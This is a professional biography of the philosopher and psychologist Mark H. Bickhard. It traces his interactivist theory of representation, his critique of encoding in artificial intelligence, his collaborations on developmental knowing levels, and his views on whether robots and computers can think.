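# Mark H. Bickhard: a professional biography

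## Training at the University of Chicago, 1963 to 1973

Mark H. Bickhard (born 1945) is an American theoretical psychologist and philosopher. Since 1990 he has taught at Lehigh University in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where he holds the Henry R. Luce chair in cognitive robotics and the philosophy of knowledge. In a review of Bickhard's book *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons*, Lundh (2025) calls him primarily a philosopher, with theoretical psychology among his main interests. His central contribution is interactivism and the wider account of mind he built on it. According to interactivism, an animal, a person or a machine represents the world by anticipating what it could do there.

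The chair is an odd one for a man with a doctorate in human development who had spent the previous eighteen years teaching educational psychology at the University of Texas at Austin. It makes sense given the question he works on, which is how anything can have representations at all. A representation is a state or activity of a system that is about something and can be true or false of it. The question applies equally to a child with a toy block, a frog or a robot. Bickhard's answer depends on how an acting system picks its next action, a problem that anyone who builds a robot has to solve in practice. *Interactivism*, his 2009 chapter for a handbook of the philosophy of psychology, treats robots as a continuation of the same evolution of agents that produced representation in animals.

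### From physics to human development

Bickhard entered the University of Chicago in 1963 to study physics. He found that the university kept the interesting physics for graduate students, and he moved to mathematics before taking any physics courses. He received his B.S. in mathematics in 1966. The dates of his education come from his *Vita* (2016), and the story comes from his *Biographical Statement*, an undated page that he wrote largely as a joke. The page's running joke is that he has worried since early adolescence about how he could possibly know that there is a world, and that the Lehigh post finally gave him a job description to match. That worry is a fair statement of the problem of representation.

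In the fall of 1966 Bickhard joined Chicago's Committee on Human Development, an interdisciplinary graduate program. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Evolution of a division* (2015), the university created it in 1930 as the Committee on Child Development and renamed it ten years later; it is now the Department of Comparative Human Development. The sociologist Gerald Handel recalls in *Letters to the editor* that the field was so unfamiliar at first that students in the late 1940s asked the chairman who would ever hire them.

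Robert LeVine, who taught in the program from 1960 to 1976, throughout Bickhard's time there, attributed its long survival to its tolerance of disagreement among specialists. Other universities, he said, had tried to unite the social sciences under one theory. UChicago News' *Comparative Human Development celebrates 75th anniversary* reports these remarks from an anniversary speech. Such speeches are usually warm, but LeVine's description fits what Bickhard did at Chicago. Bickhard took an M.S. in statistics in 1970, trained as a clinician, and wrote a theoretical dissertation, for which he received the Ph.D. in 1973. By then he had been teaching in Texas for a year.

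Bickhard did his clinical internship at the university's Counseling Center from 1969 to 1971. The psychologist Carl Rogers, who laid the foundations of nondirective therapy, had come to Chicago to establish the center, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Carl R. Rogers Collection*. When the university eliminated its clinical program, members of the center organized a low-fee community practice on their own time and at their own expense. Bickhard worked there as a psychotherapist until the summer of 1972.

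He also held jobs as a statistician and, from 1964, as a computer programmer. The programming may have influenced his theory, since his model consists of states, switches and procedures that call other procedures. This is a guess, though, and Bickhard himself traces such ideas to automata theory, the mathematics of abstract machines.

### The dissertation

Bickhard's dissertation was titled "A Model of Developmental and Psychological Processes". Part of it appeared under the same title in 1980 as a 56-page article in *Genetic Psychology Monographs*. ("Genetic" here has its older sense of "developmental".) The dissertation was about cognition, specifically what it is for a system to represent its surroundings and how a person comes to reflect on his or her own mind. Bickhard says in *Interactivism*, his 2009 introduction to a special issue of the journal *Synthese*, that the work began from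 a strict process framework, meaning that he set out to explain the mind entirely by organized activity, without assuming any underlying fixed mental items.

Abstract machines suited that purpose because one can define them by their states and the rules for moving between them, without stipulating that any state means anything. Bickhard complains that most computer models of the mind put representations in at the start and so cannot explain what a representation is. The other main source was the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Bickhard's *Publications Chronologically* lists a 1982 paper whose title combines the two, "Automata Theory, Artificial Intelligence, and Genetic Epistemology", which he wrote by invitation for a special issue on Piaget.

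### A system with two final states

Bickhard's *Levels of Representationality* (1998) explains most of the theory through one extended example, a small control system that is part of an animal or robot. The system interacts repeatedly with its environment and eventually stops in one of two internal states, A or B. Which state it reaches depends partly on its own organization and partly on the environment, so the final states sort environments into two sets. If f(e) is the state in which the system stops after interacting with environment e, then state A picks out the environments for which f(e) = A, and state B picks out the rest.

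Nothing inside the system describes either set. When it stops in A, the only information available to it is that it is in A and not in B. Bickhard calls this implicit definition, a term from logic. A set of axioms implicitly defines whatever structures satisfy it, and the system implicitly defines its A-type environments in much the same way. The system more closely resembles a recognizer in automata theory, an abstract machine that reads a string of symbols and halts in a state that marks the string as accepted or rejected. A recognizer only reads its input, but Bickhard's system also produces outputs that affect its next inputs, so it sorts environments rather than strings.

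So far the system has no representation, or at most a forerunner of it. Suppose it also has a goal in the minimal sense that a thermostat does, with a set point and a switch that keeps some process running until the system meets the set point. Two procedures, P and Q, might each achieve this goal, and final state A makes P available while final state B makes Q available. Stopping in A now indicates that P would work in the current surroundings, which can be false. If the system runs P and misses the goal, the failure registers inside the system as an unmet set point, which can start another procedure or a round of learning. No outside observer has to compare the system with the world to identify the error.

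This is what Bickhard means by representation in its minimal form. The system must be able to have a goal without representing it, because an account that explains representation by a represented goal would be circular.

He often uses a frog as the example. A certain pattern of visual scanning usually ends in state A when a fly is near, and state A makes a certain tongue flick available. The frog then represents its situation as one in which it could flick and eat. On Bickhard's account, it does not represent a fly, although flies have to be there often enough for the frog to survive. If someone tosses a pebble in front of the frog, the indication that it could flick and eat is false, and the frog can find this out by flicking.

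Bickhard argues that state A is not the frog's code for "fly", as many psychologists would prefer to say, because an encoding gets its meaning by standing in for something already represented. Three dots in Morse code stand for the letter S, which makes it possible to send the letter by telegraph, but the code works only for people who already know the letter. State A does in fact correspond to flies, but the frog has no earlier representation of flies for A to stand in for. Bickhard calls the assumption that all representation is encoding "encodingism", and the case against it became the core of his later work on artificial intelligence.

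An indication also depends on many conditions that are not represented explicitly. A thermostat works only if the room does not lose heat faster than the heater supplies it, yet nothing in the wiring represents that condition. Bickhard calls such conditions functional presuppositions, and one of his examples seems to reflect his years as a therapist. John is reticent and cautious around women and generally acts as if they were dangerous, though if asked he may say that he is lonely and drawn to them. Bickhard suggests that danger is simply the condition under which John's behavior would be appropriate. John need not have any explicit belief about it, not even the unconscious one that people would usually attribute to him. Bickhard thinks that such presuppositions, and goals that are implicit in the same way, account for much of what people ascribe to the Unconscious.

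### What came from Piaget

Other theories of mind start with representations of objects, but on the view that the frog example illustrates, Bickhard has to build them out of possible actions. To do this he drew on Piaget's genetic epistemology, the study of how knowledge develops, which holds that children construct knowledge through action.

A toy block offers a child many possible interactions, such as looking at one face, turning the block over or dropping it. The child can get from any of these to any other, because turning the block brings hidden faces into view. The whole organized set also survives most events. It remains available when the block is put away in a toy box, since the child can open the box, but not when the block is burned. Bickhard holds that a child represents the block by having this stable set of possibilities available, and he says outright that this is basically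 Piaget's model restated.

Bickhard also uses Piaget's argument that knowledge cannot be a copy of the world, because a mind would already have to know the world to copy it. If experience cannot stamp knowledge onto a passive mind, the organism has to construct its knowledge, try it out and discard what fails. Bickhard describes his agreement with both Piaget and American pragmatism as partial. By his account, pragmatism reached Piaget from Charles Peirce and William James through James Mark Baldwin.

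Abstract machines supplied a way for a system to represent itself. The kind of system described so far, as in the block example, can represent what it might do in its environment, but not itself. Robert Campbell, a psychologist and one of Bickhard's main collaborators, explains the solution in *Giving Naturalism a Chance* (2014) using two Turing machines, the idealized computers on which the theory of computation rests. One machine interacts with the environment. The other, a level above, interacts with the first and so can know aspects of its workings, just as the first knows aspects of the world. Campbell argues that a system with a physical second level needs no third piece of hardware, because further levels can operate as virtual machines, each taking the level below as its object, with no highest level.

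These are the knowing levels. On this account, they allow people to have and know a self, as well as to be one, and to have values, which Campbell defines as goals about goals. Bickhard and Campbell later used the levels to rework Piaget's stages of development. Campbell admits that the picture of stacked Turing machines is a simplification because a plain Turing machine, for instance, has no rhythm or timing.

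### What the 1973 model lacked

Campbell dates the interactive conception of representation and the levels and degrees of self to the beginning of the theory, or nearly so. It is unclear how much of this was in the dissertation, because he cites the dissertation and the monograph as a single item, "1973/1980", and Bickhard may have made revisions in the seven years between them. Campbell was also writing four decades later, in the theory's mature vocabulary. The name "interactivism" seems to be slightly more recent than the model. Bickhard's source for the name is Rita Vuyk's 1981 survey of Piaget's work, which included an outline of Bickhard's theory.

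The largest later addition concerns normativity, the property of being able to go right or wrong. The two-state example counts a missed set point as an error, but this needs justifying, because a thermostat that leaves a room cold has failed only by the standards of the people who installed it. Bickhard grants that his notion of an indication is already normative and that this needs its own explanation.

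*The Interactivist Model* (2009) sets out Bickhard's eventual explanation, which starts from things that have to keep themselves going. A candle flame does this by melting its wax and drawing in oxygen, but burning is all it can do. A bacterium can switch activities, swimming when it is heading up a sugar gradient and tumbling when it is heading down one. Bickhard calls this ability to keep itself going by switching activities as conditions change recursive self-maintenance, and it means that things can go well or badly for the bacterium. In Campbell's example, a bacterium swims up a saccharin gradient and spends energy on something that cannot feed it, which is a mistake from the bacterium's own point of view.

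To defend the claim that such properties are real, Bickhard also had to defend emergence, the idea that new properties with their own effects can appear when simpler processes are organized. That led him to argue for a full process metaphysics, the view that the world consists fundamentally of organized processes, not particles or substances. This seems slightly at odds with his statement that interactivism had a strict process framework from the start. Probably both are true, because he built the 1973 theory in terms of processes but argued only later that everything consists of them. Campbell also counts the theory's emphasis on living organisms over artificial systems among its more recent developments.

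Bickhard describes the original model as relatively narrow and says he had little choice but to extend it. Anyone who explains representation must eventually say how it connects with language, and the existing theories of language rested on assumptions he had rejected. He could either give up the model or extend it, and he extended it first to language.

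## The University of Texas at Austin, 1972 to 1990

Bickhard joined the Department of Educational Psychology at the University of Texas at Austin as an assistant professor in 1972. He became an associate professor in 1979 and a full professor in 1986, and left for Lehigh in 1990. At Texas, he extended the model from his dissertation to language, perception and child development, and published three books about it.

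Bickhard's career at Texas started slowly. The university denied him tenure three times and granted it on the fourth try, through what he calls "a strange set of circumstances". He acknowledges that a fourth try is not supposed to be possible. He gives no dates, but American universities usually grant tenure with promotion to associate professor, so he probably received it around 1979. He also says he found writing hard at first, and that it became easier once he discovered that other people might be interested in his worries. His first journal article appeared in 1976, four years after he arrived, and his first book in 1980.

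He also kept up his clinical work. Texas licensed him as a psychologist in 1975, and he practiced psychotherapy privately from then until he left the state. Several of his early articles were about Alfred Adler, the Viennese psychiatrist who broke with Freud and founded the school of individual psychology. In 1976, Bickhard and B. L. Ford published a critical analysis of Adler's concept of "social interest", roughly a person's sense of community with others. Bickhard answered a reply to it in 1978 and wrote two more papers on Adler's theory by 1980.

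### Language as action on a shared situation

From 1977 to 1980 Bickhard was also a consultant to the Center for Psychosocial Studies in Chicago, which was then studying how people construct social meaning. His first book, *Cognition, Convention, and Communication* (1980), was on much the same subject.

Bickhard spent years trying and failing to fit his own model to the usual view of language, in which a speaker encodes a thought in words and a hearer decodes it. In his model, to represent something is to be ready to act in some ways and not others, and a speaker cannot encode that readiness in a sentence. The preface to Bickhard and Richie (1983), *On the Nature of Representation*, describes this failure as the origin of his case against encoding. He had already built the alternative, but he saw how deep the problems with the standard view went only after he had trouble with language.

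His solution was to treat an utterance as an action on a social situation. He took the idea of convention from the philosopher David Lewis, who explained conventions as solutions to coordination problems. Drivers, for example, care less about which side of the road they use than about all using the same one. Bickhard applied this to how people understand the situation they are in together. Two people talking have to settle whether they are in a job interview, quarrelling or joking, and he calls their shared understanding a situation convention. He restates the account in later work, including *The Social Ontology of Persons*.

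An utterance changes the situation convention roughly as an arithmetical operation changes a number. Adding three to five gives eight, and adding three to seven gives ten. Likewise, "yes" accepts a marriage proposal in one conversation and a cup of tea in another. The operation is the same both times, but the result depends on the situation convention it operates on.

This easily explains why meaning depends on context. It is less clear how it covers a sentence used to tell a stranger something new about a distant place, where the usual view seems natural. Bickhard can say that such a sentence also changes what the speaker and the stranger jointly take to be true, but then he needs to explain how they represent the distant place, and for that he has to rely on the rest of his theory.

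Bickhard later became dissatisfied with Lewis's definition of a convention as a regularity in behavior. He objects that a regularity need not oblige anyone to do anything. Most people sleep at night, for instance, but someone who stays up has not broken a rule. The objection is part of his later concern with normativity.

### Gibson and the case against encoding

The second book, *On the Nature of Representation*, began with conversations about perception with D. Michael Richie, Robert Hughes and James Dannemiller. Richie and Bickhard first wrote a paper on the American psychologist James Gibson (1904–1979). They found that readers could not follow it without the general argument about representation, so Bickhard expanded it into a book.

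Gibson held that perception is direct because a perceiver who moves around can pick up enough information from the light itself. Most of his contemporaries thought that the senses deliver meager data, which the mind has to enrich with memory and inference. Bickhard and Richie argue that Gibson's theory began as a simple encoding theory and moved steadily toward an interactive one, though he never recognized interaction as a separate alternative. They say his objections to mental processing are sound only against the processing of encodings. In their view, he was wrong to reject mental processing altogether, and his own mature theory is a version of it.

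Bickhard and Richie think that Gibson's critics made the same mistake in arguing against him. Shimon Ullman, and Jerry Fodor with Zenon Pylyshyn, had read Gibson as offering an encoding theory without the processing. Bickhard and Richie reply that Gibson's own arguments defeat such a theory and the encoding theories the critics preferred. This is a generous reading of Gibson, who had spent much of his career denying that perception involves mental processing at all.

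The general argument is the more lasting part of the book. It is against the claim that encodings are at least one kind of representation that needs no other kind to support it. If that claim is false, so is the stronger claim that all representation is encoding.

Bickhard and Richie first argue that encodings are never logically necessary to a system. Suppose a robot stores a symbol for "wet floor" and later reads it to decide whether to slow down. Its builder could instead give it a fast driving routine and a slow one, and let contact with a wet floor switch it straight into the slow one. The robot would then behave the same way without the symbol. Bickhard and Richie concede that this quickly becomes unwieldy, so encodings may still be efficient. Replacing ten yes-or-no symbols, for example, could take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, separate states.

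This argument is weaker than it looks, because an opponent can say that being in the slow routine is itself the robot's symbol for a wet floor. In the book's other main argument, Bickhard and Richie address that reply by asking what would give such a symbol its meaning. Morse code gets its meaning from letters, but an independent encoding has no such source. One can say only that it represents whatever it represents, which does not specify anything. They conclude that the idea of an independent encoding is incoherent.

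A defender of encoding would probably answer that a state gets its meaning from its causes, so a state regularly caused by wet floors is about wet floors. Bickhard denied this in the case of the frog, because the connection between its state and flies was available only to an observer, not to the frog. The dispute depends on whether a representation has to mean something to the system that has it, which Bickhard assumes and many philosophers who explain meaning by causes do not.

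The book still allows for encodings. Once a system can indicate what its interactions have led to, it can define encodings in terms of those indications.

### Cooper, Campbell and the knowing levels

*On the Nature of Representation* thanks two other people who became important collaborators of Bickhard's, Robert G. Cooper and Robert L. Campbell. Cooper was a developmental psychologist at Texas who studied how infants and children understand number. He and Bickhard worked together from the 1970s, at first on how children come to understand what a family is. Their 1989 paper with N. V. Wedemeyer examined whether a child's cognitive stage, sex and family circumstances affected how complex that understanding was.

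Cooper also joined Bickhard in defending Piaget from some of his critics. Bickhard, Cooper and Mace (1985) argue that objections to Piaget's use of stages to explain development often rest on assumptions left over from logical positivism, the philosophy that tied scientific meaning to what observation can verify. They say these assumptions are hard to notice and seriously distort how psychologists understand development.

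Campbell came to Texas as a graduate student and worked on Cooper's studies of children's mathematics. He finished his doctorate in 1986, after joining IBM's research laboratory. That year he and Bickhard published *Knowing Levels and Developmental Stages*, a short book that replaces Piaget's stages with the hierarchy of knowing levels from Bickhard's early work. The two later co-edited a journal. Campbell nonetheless credits Piaget, writing in *Jean Piaget's Genetic Epistemology* (2006) that developmental psychology would not exist without him.

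*Self and Values* (Campbell and Christopher, 1996), which applies the 1986 book to moral development, has the clearest examples of the levels. At the first level, a child knows the world by interacting with it. A toddler tries to make her mother laugh, and feels better when it works. Her success may also win approval or ease a tense moment in the family, but she isn't trying to do either. Her way of acting depends on these effects, though she knows nothing about them.

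At the second level, which children reach at around age four, the child can know about what goes on at the first level. She can think about her own goals and have values, which are goals about goals. For example, a child who doesn't want to make her father unhappy may give up the goal of playing with the things on his desk. She can also understand that other people's beliefs may be false. In a standard test, a child sees someone move an object while its owner is out of the room, and has to say where the owner will look for it. Campbell and Christopher take success on this test at about age four as a sign that the second level has begun.

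By this point the child has a working picture of herself, but she cannot examine it until she reaches a third level. Some years later, the girl who used to make her mother laugh might ask whether she wants to be someone who turns everything into a joke. She can compare the person she thinks she is with the people she might become, and try to change. Campbell and Christopher think this is how a person forms an identity.

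New values do not automatically replace old habits. Someone may decide that speaking up is good and still act as if it were dangerous. The 1986 book allows for such conflicts between levels, which are familiar to psychotherapists.

Children reach knowing levels, like Piaget's stages, in a fixed order. The order of the levels is fixed because a child cannot reach the third level without a second level to know about. Psychologists have often read Piaget's stages as overall structures that govern everything a child thinks at a given age, although Campbell and Christopher note that Piaget did not mean this. A knowing level, by contrast, is only a capacity, so a child of six may reflect well on her friendships and not at all on how she does arithmetic.

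Campbell and Bickhard also separate two processes that Piaget tended to conflate. One is equilibration, in which a child's knowledge becomes better organized and more stable. The other is reflective abstraction, in which the child becomes aware of something that was only implicit in her activity. On their account, only reflective abstraction moves a child up a level.

Uneven performance cannot count against the theory, but the theory can still be tested because it predicts that no child can reflect in any area of life until the second level is available. *Stage Fright* (2018), a paper by Bickhard and the psychologist Jedediah Allen, tests this prediction with a new task in which children reason about objects. Allen and Bickhard report evidence that a general ability to reflect develops at about age four and makes possible the social, emotional and cognitive changes of that age. They acknowledge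 that most researchers do not explain those changes by a single general development.

### Perceiving duration

Richie and Bickhard's "The Ability to Perceive Duration" (1988), one of Bickhard's few experimental papers from Texas, was also about the difference between having an ability and understanding what it involves. It examined how children's perception of time relates to their logical concept of it. Piaget had studied the concept by asking children to compare durations when speed and distance also varied. When two toy trains run for the same time, a young child may say that the one that went farther ran longer.

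A mistake like this could mean that the child does not perceive duration well, or that she perceives it but cannot yet combine it correctly with speed and distance. Droit-Volet and Wearden (2001) cite Richie and Bickhard, along with three other studies, for the second explanation. They add that children under about eight may lack the cognitive skills such tasks require. Two of the other studies were from the 1970s, so the 1988 paper supported an existing explanation. That explanation fits the general approach of the knowing levels, since a child can adjust her behavior to how long things last before she can reason about duration.

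### Fodor's argument that concepts are innate

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), the American philosopher who had also criticized Gibson, raised a more fundamental objection to Piaget's view that children construct their knowledge. He argued that children cannot learn basic concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* counts his case for innate concepts among his best-known work.

The argument assumes that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it. Suppose an adult teaches a child the word "zib," which means a small red thing. The child has to guess the meaning and check it against examples, but she can make the guess only if she already has the concepts *small* and *red*. Learning can therefore combine old concepts but cannot supply a new basic one. Fodor also thought that most words express concepts with no simpler parts, since attempts to define them nearly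 always fail. It follows that most of the concepts people have words for, seemingly even the concept of a carburetor, are innate and merely triggered by experience.

Campbell and Bickhard answered Fodor in "A Deconstruction of Fodor's Anticonstructivism", which they presented to the Jean Piaget Society in 1985 and published in 1987. They accept part of his reasoning. Bickhard and Richie had already argued that if all representations are encodings, new basic ones can never arise, because a system can only build from the encodings it already has. Fodor concluded that the basic ones must be innate. Campbell and Bickhard reply that innate concepts must come from evolution, which would face the same obstacle. Since there were once no representations on Earth and now there are, new ones must be able to emerge somehow. If they can emerge in evolution, Fodor has given no reason why they cannot emerge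 in a child.

Fodor has a good answer to part of this. His argument is about learning, in which a thinker arrives at a new concept by reasoning with ones they already have. Natural selection changes genes, and so brains, without requiring a hypothesis that contains the new concept. Fodor could therefore accept that evolution produces basic concepts and still deny that anyone learns them.

This answer keeps the premise about learning but concedes too much for the conclusion to hold. If a process without hypotheses can produce a new concept over many generations, then a child who did not get a concept by testing hypotheses was not necessarily born with it. A child also changes by trying things and keeping what works, often without framing any hypothesis, and Campbell and Bickhard think that knowledge grows in this way. Their reply therefore defeats Fodor's claim that basic concepts have to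 be innate. It does not establish that children construct them, and a large gap remains between a frog's readiness to flick its tongue and the concept of a carburetor.

Others also thought that innateness left the origin of concepts unexplained. In "The Development and Functioning of Thought", a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko calls the position of Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky "providential innatism". Bickhard later applied the argument to both sides of the debate. In *Stepping off the pendulum*, Allen and Bickhard (2013) contend that those who trace knowledge to innate endowment and those who trace it to experience share mistaken assumptions about representation. The journal *Cognitive Development* told them that the paper was among its five most cited from 2014 to mid-2016.

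### An early interest in machines

Bickhard's move to a chair in cognitive robotics in 1990 was less abrupt than it might seem from his department. He did programming work until 1978, and in Chicago in the summer of 1973 he helped design a software system and a computer language for handling national survey data. In 1982 he published a paper in a philosophy journal, the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*, connecting automata theory and artificial intelligence with Piaget.

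The 1983 book refers readers to that paper for more on the rivalry between encoding and interaction, which suggests he thought machines and children raised the same problem. As Campbell and Christopher explain his theory, a robot could have knowledge if it had goals and could interact competently with its surroundings. A desktop computer running an artificial intelligence program does not qualify, because it has no goals and does not interact with anything.

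## The Lehigh chair and the work on artificial intelligence, from 1990

The Henry Luce Foundation helped fund the post that brought Bickhard to Lehigh in 1990. It started its program of professorships in 1969 to encourage interdisciplinary teaching and research at private American colleges and universities, according to Oberlin College, which later won one. The foundation paid for each new chair for a limited time. At Harvard, it covered a film study professor's salary for five years and some of the cost of starting a program, as The Harvard Crimson's *Luce Foundation Endows Film Study Professorship* reports. Princeton University's *Princeton awarded Henry R. Luce Professorship in Information Technology, Consciousness and Culture* (2000) describes a six-year grant with a possible three-year extension, after which the university continues the professorship.

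Bickhard's chair seems to have followed this pattern. He lists a three-year, $350,000 extension for 1995 to 1998, so the first grant probably ran for five years. The extension came to about $117,000 a year. He kept the title after it ended, presumably at Lehigh's expense.

On *Mark Bickhard's Home Page*, Bickhard credits Donald Campbell and Norman Melchert with creating the position and adds, "I bear no responsibility for the fancy title". Melchert was a philosopher at Lehigh. Campbell (1916–1996), a psychologist there, argued that knowledge grows by variation and selection, much as species evolve. Bickhard already thought of learning in a similar way, which would explain why Campbell wanted him. A long paper by Bickhard and Campbell on variation and selection appeared in 2003, after Campbell's death.

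Bickhard uses "cognitive robotics" for the view that cognition arises in systems that act in the world and do not only process inputs from it. He had already worked on the philosophy of knowledge. His appointment covered philosophy, psychology, cognitive science, biology, counseling and computer science, and he taught courses such as "The Minds of Men and Robots" and "Robophilosophy".

He directed Lehigh's cognitive science program from 1992 to 2003 and its Complex Systems Research Group from 1999 to 2005. In 2000 he also became director of the new Institute for Interactivist Studies. According to Lehigh, the institute's purposes are to build on interest in the model, promote research on it and make Lehigh more visible to the people doing that research. Its main activity is a summer institute, which met every two years from 2001 to 2015, first at Lehigh and then in Copenhagen, Clemson, Paris,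 Vancouver, Syros, Tampa and Ankara. A later one took place over Zoom.

### The impasse

Bickhard's main work on artificial intelligence is a book he wrote with Loren Terveen, a computer scientist who studied human-computer interfaces at AT&T Bell Laboratories. *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (Bickhard and Terveen, 1995) argues that both fields had reached an impasse because they assumed that all representation is encoding. Bickhard and Terveen trace the consequences through most of the major projects of the time, including SOAR, a general problem-solving system; CYC, an attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand; and the neural networks then known as parallel distributed processing. They also discuss Rodney Brooks's robots, which used layers of simple behaviors and had no central model of the world. In their view, many critics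 had noticed symptoms of the problem, but hardly anyone had seen the cause.

The 1983 book with Richie already contained the core of the argument, that an encoding has no meaning unless it can borrow it from something else. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, a 1993 paper from the period when he and Terveen were preparing their book, Bickhard turns this into an argument about levels. Suppose a computer stores a telegram. A pattern of bits stands in for three dots, which stand in for the letter S. These stand-ins are useful because a wire can carry dots and a processor can rearrange bits very fast, but neither the dots nor the bits add any meaning to what they borrow from the letter.

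People can define symbols in terms of other symbols through any number of such definitions, but there must be a bottom level, or none of the symbols would have a meaning. If all representation is encoding, the symbols at the bottom level must also be encodings. By the 1983 argument, a symbol at that level would have no meaning and so would not be an encoding, so the assumption contradicts itself.

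Computer programs, like Morse code, avoid the problem because people supply the meaning. A programmer who makes a variable stand for a room's temperature knows what temperature is, but the program can run without that knowledge.

Most defenders of encoding try to supply the bottom level through the senses, by taking a state of the eye or brain to represent whatever it regularly corresponds to. Bickhard objects that only an observer can see the correspondence, and that correspondences are far too common for all of them to be representations. The rings of a tree correspond to its age, but nobody thinks the tree represents its age. He finds the same mistake in Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on Gibson. They start from the reasonable point that a useful visual system must be sensitive to light, but conclude that it must register *that* the light is a certain way, which already credits the system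 with a representation.

Correspondence also makes mistakes hard to explain. If a state represents a fly because it corresponds to a fly, the representation is correct whenever the correspondence holds, and when the correspondence fails there is no representation to be wrong. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to solve this problem, but Bickhard thinks even a successful solution would fall short, because it would define error only from the point of view of someone who can see both the system and the world. He wants a theory of representation to explain how the system itself can detect its errors.

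Bickhard demands that a system be able to detect its own errors, but he imposes this demand only on the most basic kind of representation, from which he hopes to build the others. It does not apply to a belief about an ancient battle, for example, which could be false even if nobody will ever be able to find out. He also connects the demand with learning, since a system that cannot register a failure has nothing to prompt it to change. His slogan is that "only anticipations can be falsified; therefore only anticipations can be learned."

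### An objection from maps

Shalin (2000) reviewed the 1995 book in *Minds and Machines*. The most direct challenge to Bickhard's theory is probably a later paper by the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, "Action guidance is not enough, representations need correspondence too".

A map shows why one might think so. A visitor using a map of an unfamiliar city is ready to turn left at one corner and right at the next, and Bickhard's theory describes that readiness well. But she reaches her destination because the lines on the map have the same layout as the streets, and an account of her readiness alone leaves that out. Gładziejewski therefore wants a theory with two factors, guidance and correspondence.

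Bickhard answered in a 2018 paper with E. Oguz, "Representing is something that we do, not a structure that we 'use'". The title indicates his argument. A map helps only someone who can read it, and reading it already involves representing, so a map in the mind would need something else in the mind to read it. Twenty years earlier, Bickhard had made the related complaint that the most common error among theorists who start from action was a lingering commitment to correspondence.

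The reply works against inner maps that need readers. It works less well against the more modest claim that a match between a system's organization and its surroundings explains why its anticipations come true. Bickhard largely accepts that claim. In the 1993 paper he grants that correspondences between a frog's neural activity and the light help the frog respond appropriately, but he denies that they represent anything to the frog. So the two sides may agree about what happens in the frog but disagree about which part of it should be called representation.

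### How a robot could be wrong

*Robots and Representations*, a paper for a 1998 conference in Zurich, sets out Bickhard's proposed alternative to encodings. In the artificial intelligence he was criticizing, a system receives inputs, processes them and perhaps produces an output. A robot's outputs change its surroundings, or its place in them, and so affect its next inputs. This allows the robot to anticipate what will happen to it if it acts.

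A cleaning robot can serve as an example, though it is not Bickhard's. Its subroutine for driving forward one meter ends in one of two internal states, depending on whether anything has pressed the bumper. Before moving, the robot sets two pointers, one to the subroutine and the other to a place in memory that will contain a 1 if the drive ends with the bumper untouched. Together the pointers indicate that driving forward would end in that state, which is true only if the floor ahead is clear enough. If the robot's camera has missed a glass door, the door presses the bumper and the 1 does not appear. The indication was false, and the robot can detect this without any description of glass or doors.

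Bickhard uses pointers because they are only addresses in memory, which keeps the account from being circular. For the same reason, the outcome they pick out has to be a state of the robot. An outcome such as "the corridor is empty" would itself need to be represented.

The robot bases these indications on what has happened before. For instance, if it has just driven forward and nothing has touched its bumper, that may indicate that it can now turn left and drive again. Such links can grow into large webs of possible actions, and Bickhard models knowledge of an object, such as the toy block, as a web that stays intact through many changes.

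The indications also help an animal or robot choose what to do. A frog that sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk could flick its tongue or jump into the water, and needs some basis for choosing. Bickhard thinks that any robot with many options must choose by anticipated outcomes, so engineers who solve that problem have built something that represents, whether they recognize it or not. In his account, a neural network that sorts patterns does the job of a sense organ. The robot can use the result to set up its indications, but the result does not itself represent whatever caused the pattern.

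These conditions are easy to meet. A web browser that requests a page, waits for a reply and registers a failure if none comes seems to meet them as well as the robot does. One could accept that the browser has a trace of representation, or ask, as Bickhard eventually did, why a missing reply should count as an error for the browser and not just for the person waiting.

### Whether computers can think

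In 1998 Bickhard described what goes on in moderately complex robots as "representational for the robot, not just for an observer". By 2015 he was much stricter. In *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, Faggella (2015) reports Bickhard's view that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, could not think, because it did not interact with the world and, more fundamentally, because nothing it did could succeed or fail in the sense that a kidney fails when it stops filtering blood. "I don't think computers could ever have normativity," Bickhard said.

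His reason was thermodynamic. Unlike a candle flame or a bacterium, a rock needs nothing to keep existing and can sit unchanged for billions of years. Bickhard said that every part of a computer or robot is like the rock. A robot's battery runs down, but the robot does not have to rebuild itself to go on existing.

On this view, the bumper and the pointers are no longer enough. Bickhard's work with the philosopher Cliff Hooker at the University of Newcastle in Australia probably contributed to this change. He spent six weeks there in 1995 with Hooker and his graduate students. Wayne Christensen, also from Newcastle, made two visits to Lehigh in 1998 and 1999 to work on Bickhard's model. The Australian Research Council funded their research on emergence, and in 2001 it supported an exchange between Newcastle, Lehigh and the Basque Country on the principles of autonomous systems. Campbell cites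 a 2002 paper by Christensen and Bickhard among the sources for the full argument that the world consists of processes. But Bickhard had offered some account of function as early as 1993, so this was at most a change of emphasis.

He did not rule out thinking machines. He told Faggella that future robots might have a stake in the world, in which case it would matter to them whether they were right about what they could do. He said that robots are too complicated to design in full, so they will have to learn their way around as infants do, and that a robot might come to have a stake in preserving what it had learned and become.

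In "Robot Sociality" (2014), Bickhard also asked whether robots could have a social life. It became a book chapter in 2017 with the subtitle "Genuine or Simulation?". On his theory of language, the answer presumably depends on whether a robot can share an understanding of a situation or can only behave as if it did. In Brain Inspired's *BI 109 Mark Bickhard* (2021), a two-hour podcast interview, he spent about ten minutes on artificial intelligence and still maintained that the encoding view of representation was holding the field back. Bickhard appears to have published nothing on large language models, and his interviews about machines concern whether they can think, not whether they are dangerous.

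### The impasse in 2026

The publisher's description of the 1995 book presents a thesis about meaning and also predicts that any research program built on encodingism must fail in the end. It attributes the failure of several projects to encodingism. The prediction has not held up as a forecast of what machines would be able to do. In 2026 AI systems write software, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks as agents. These systems came from neural networks, not from hand-built collections of facts like CYC. Bickhard and Terveen had criticized both approaches.

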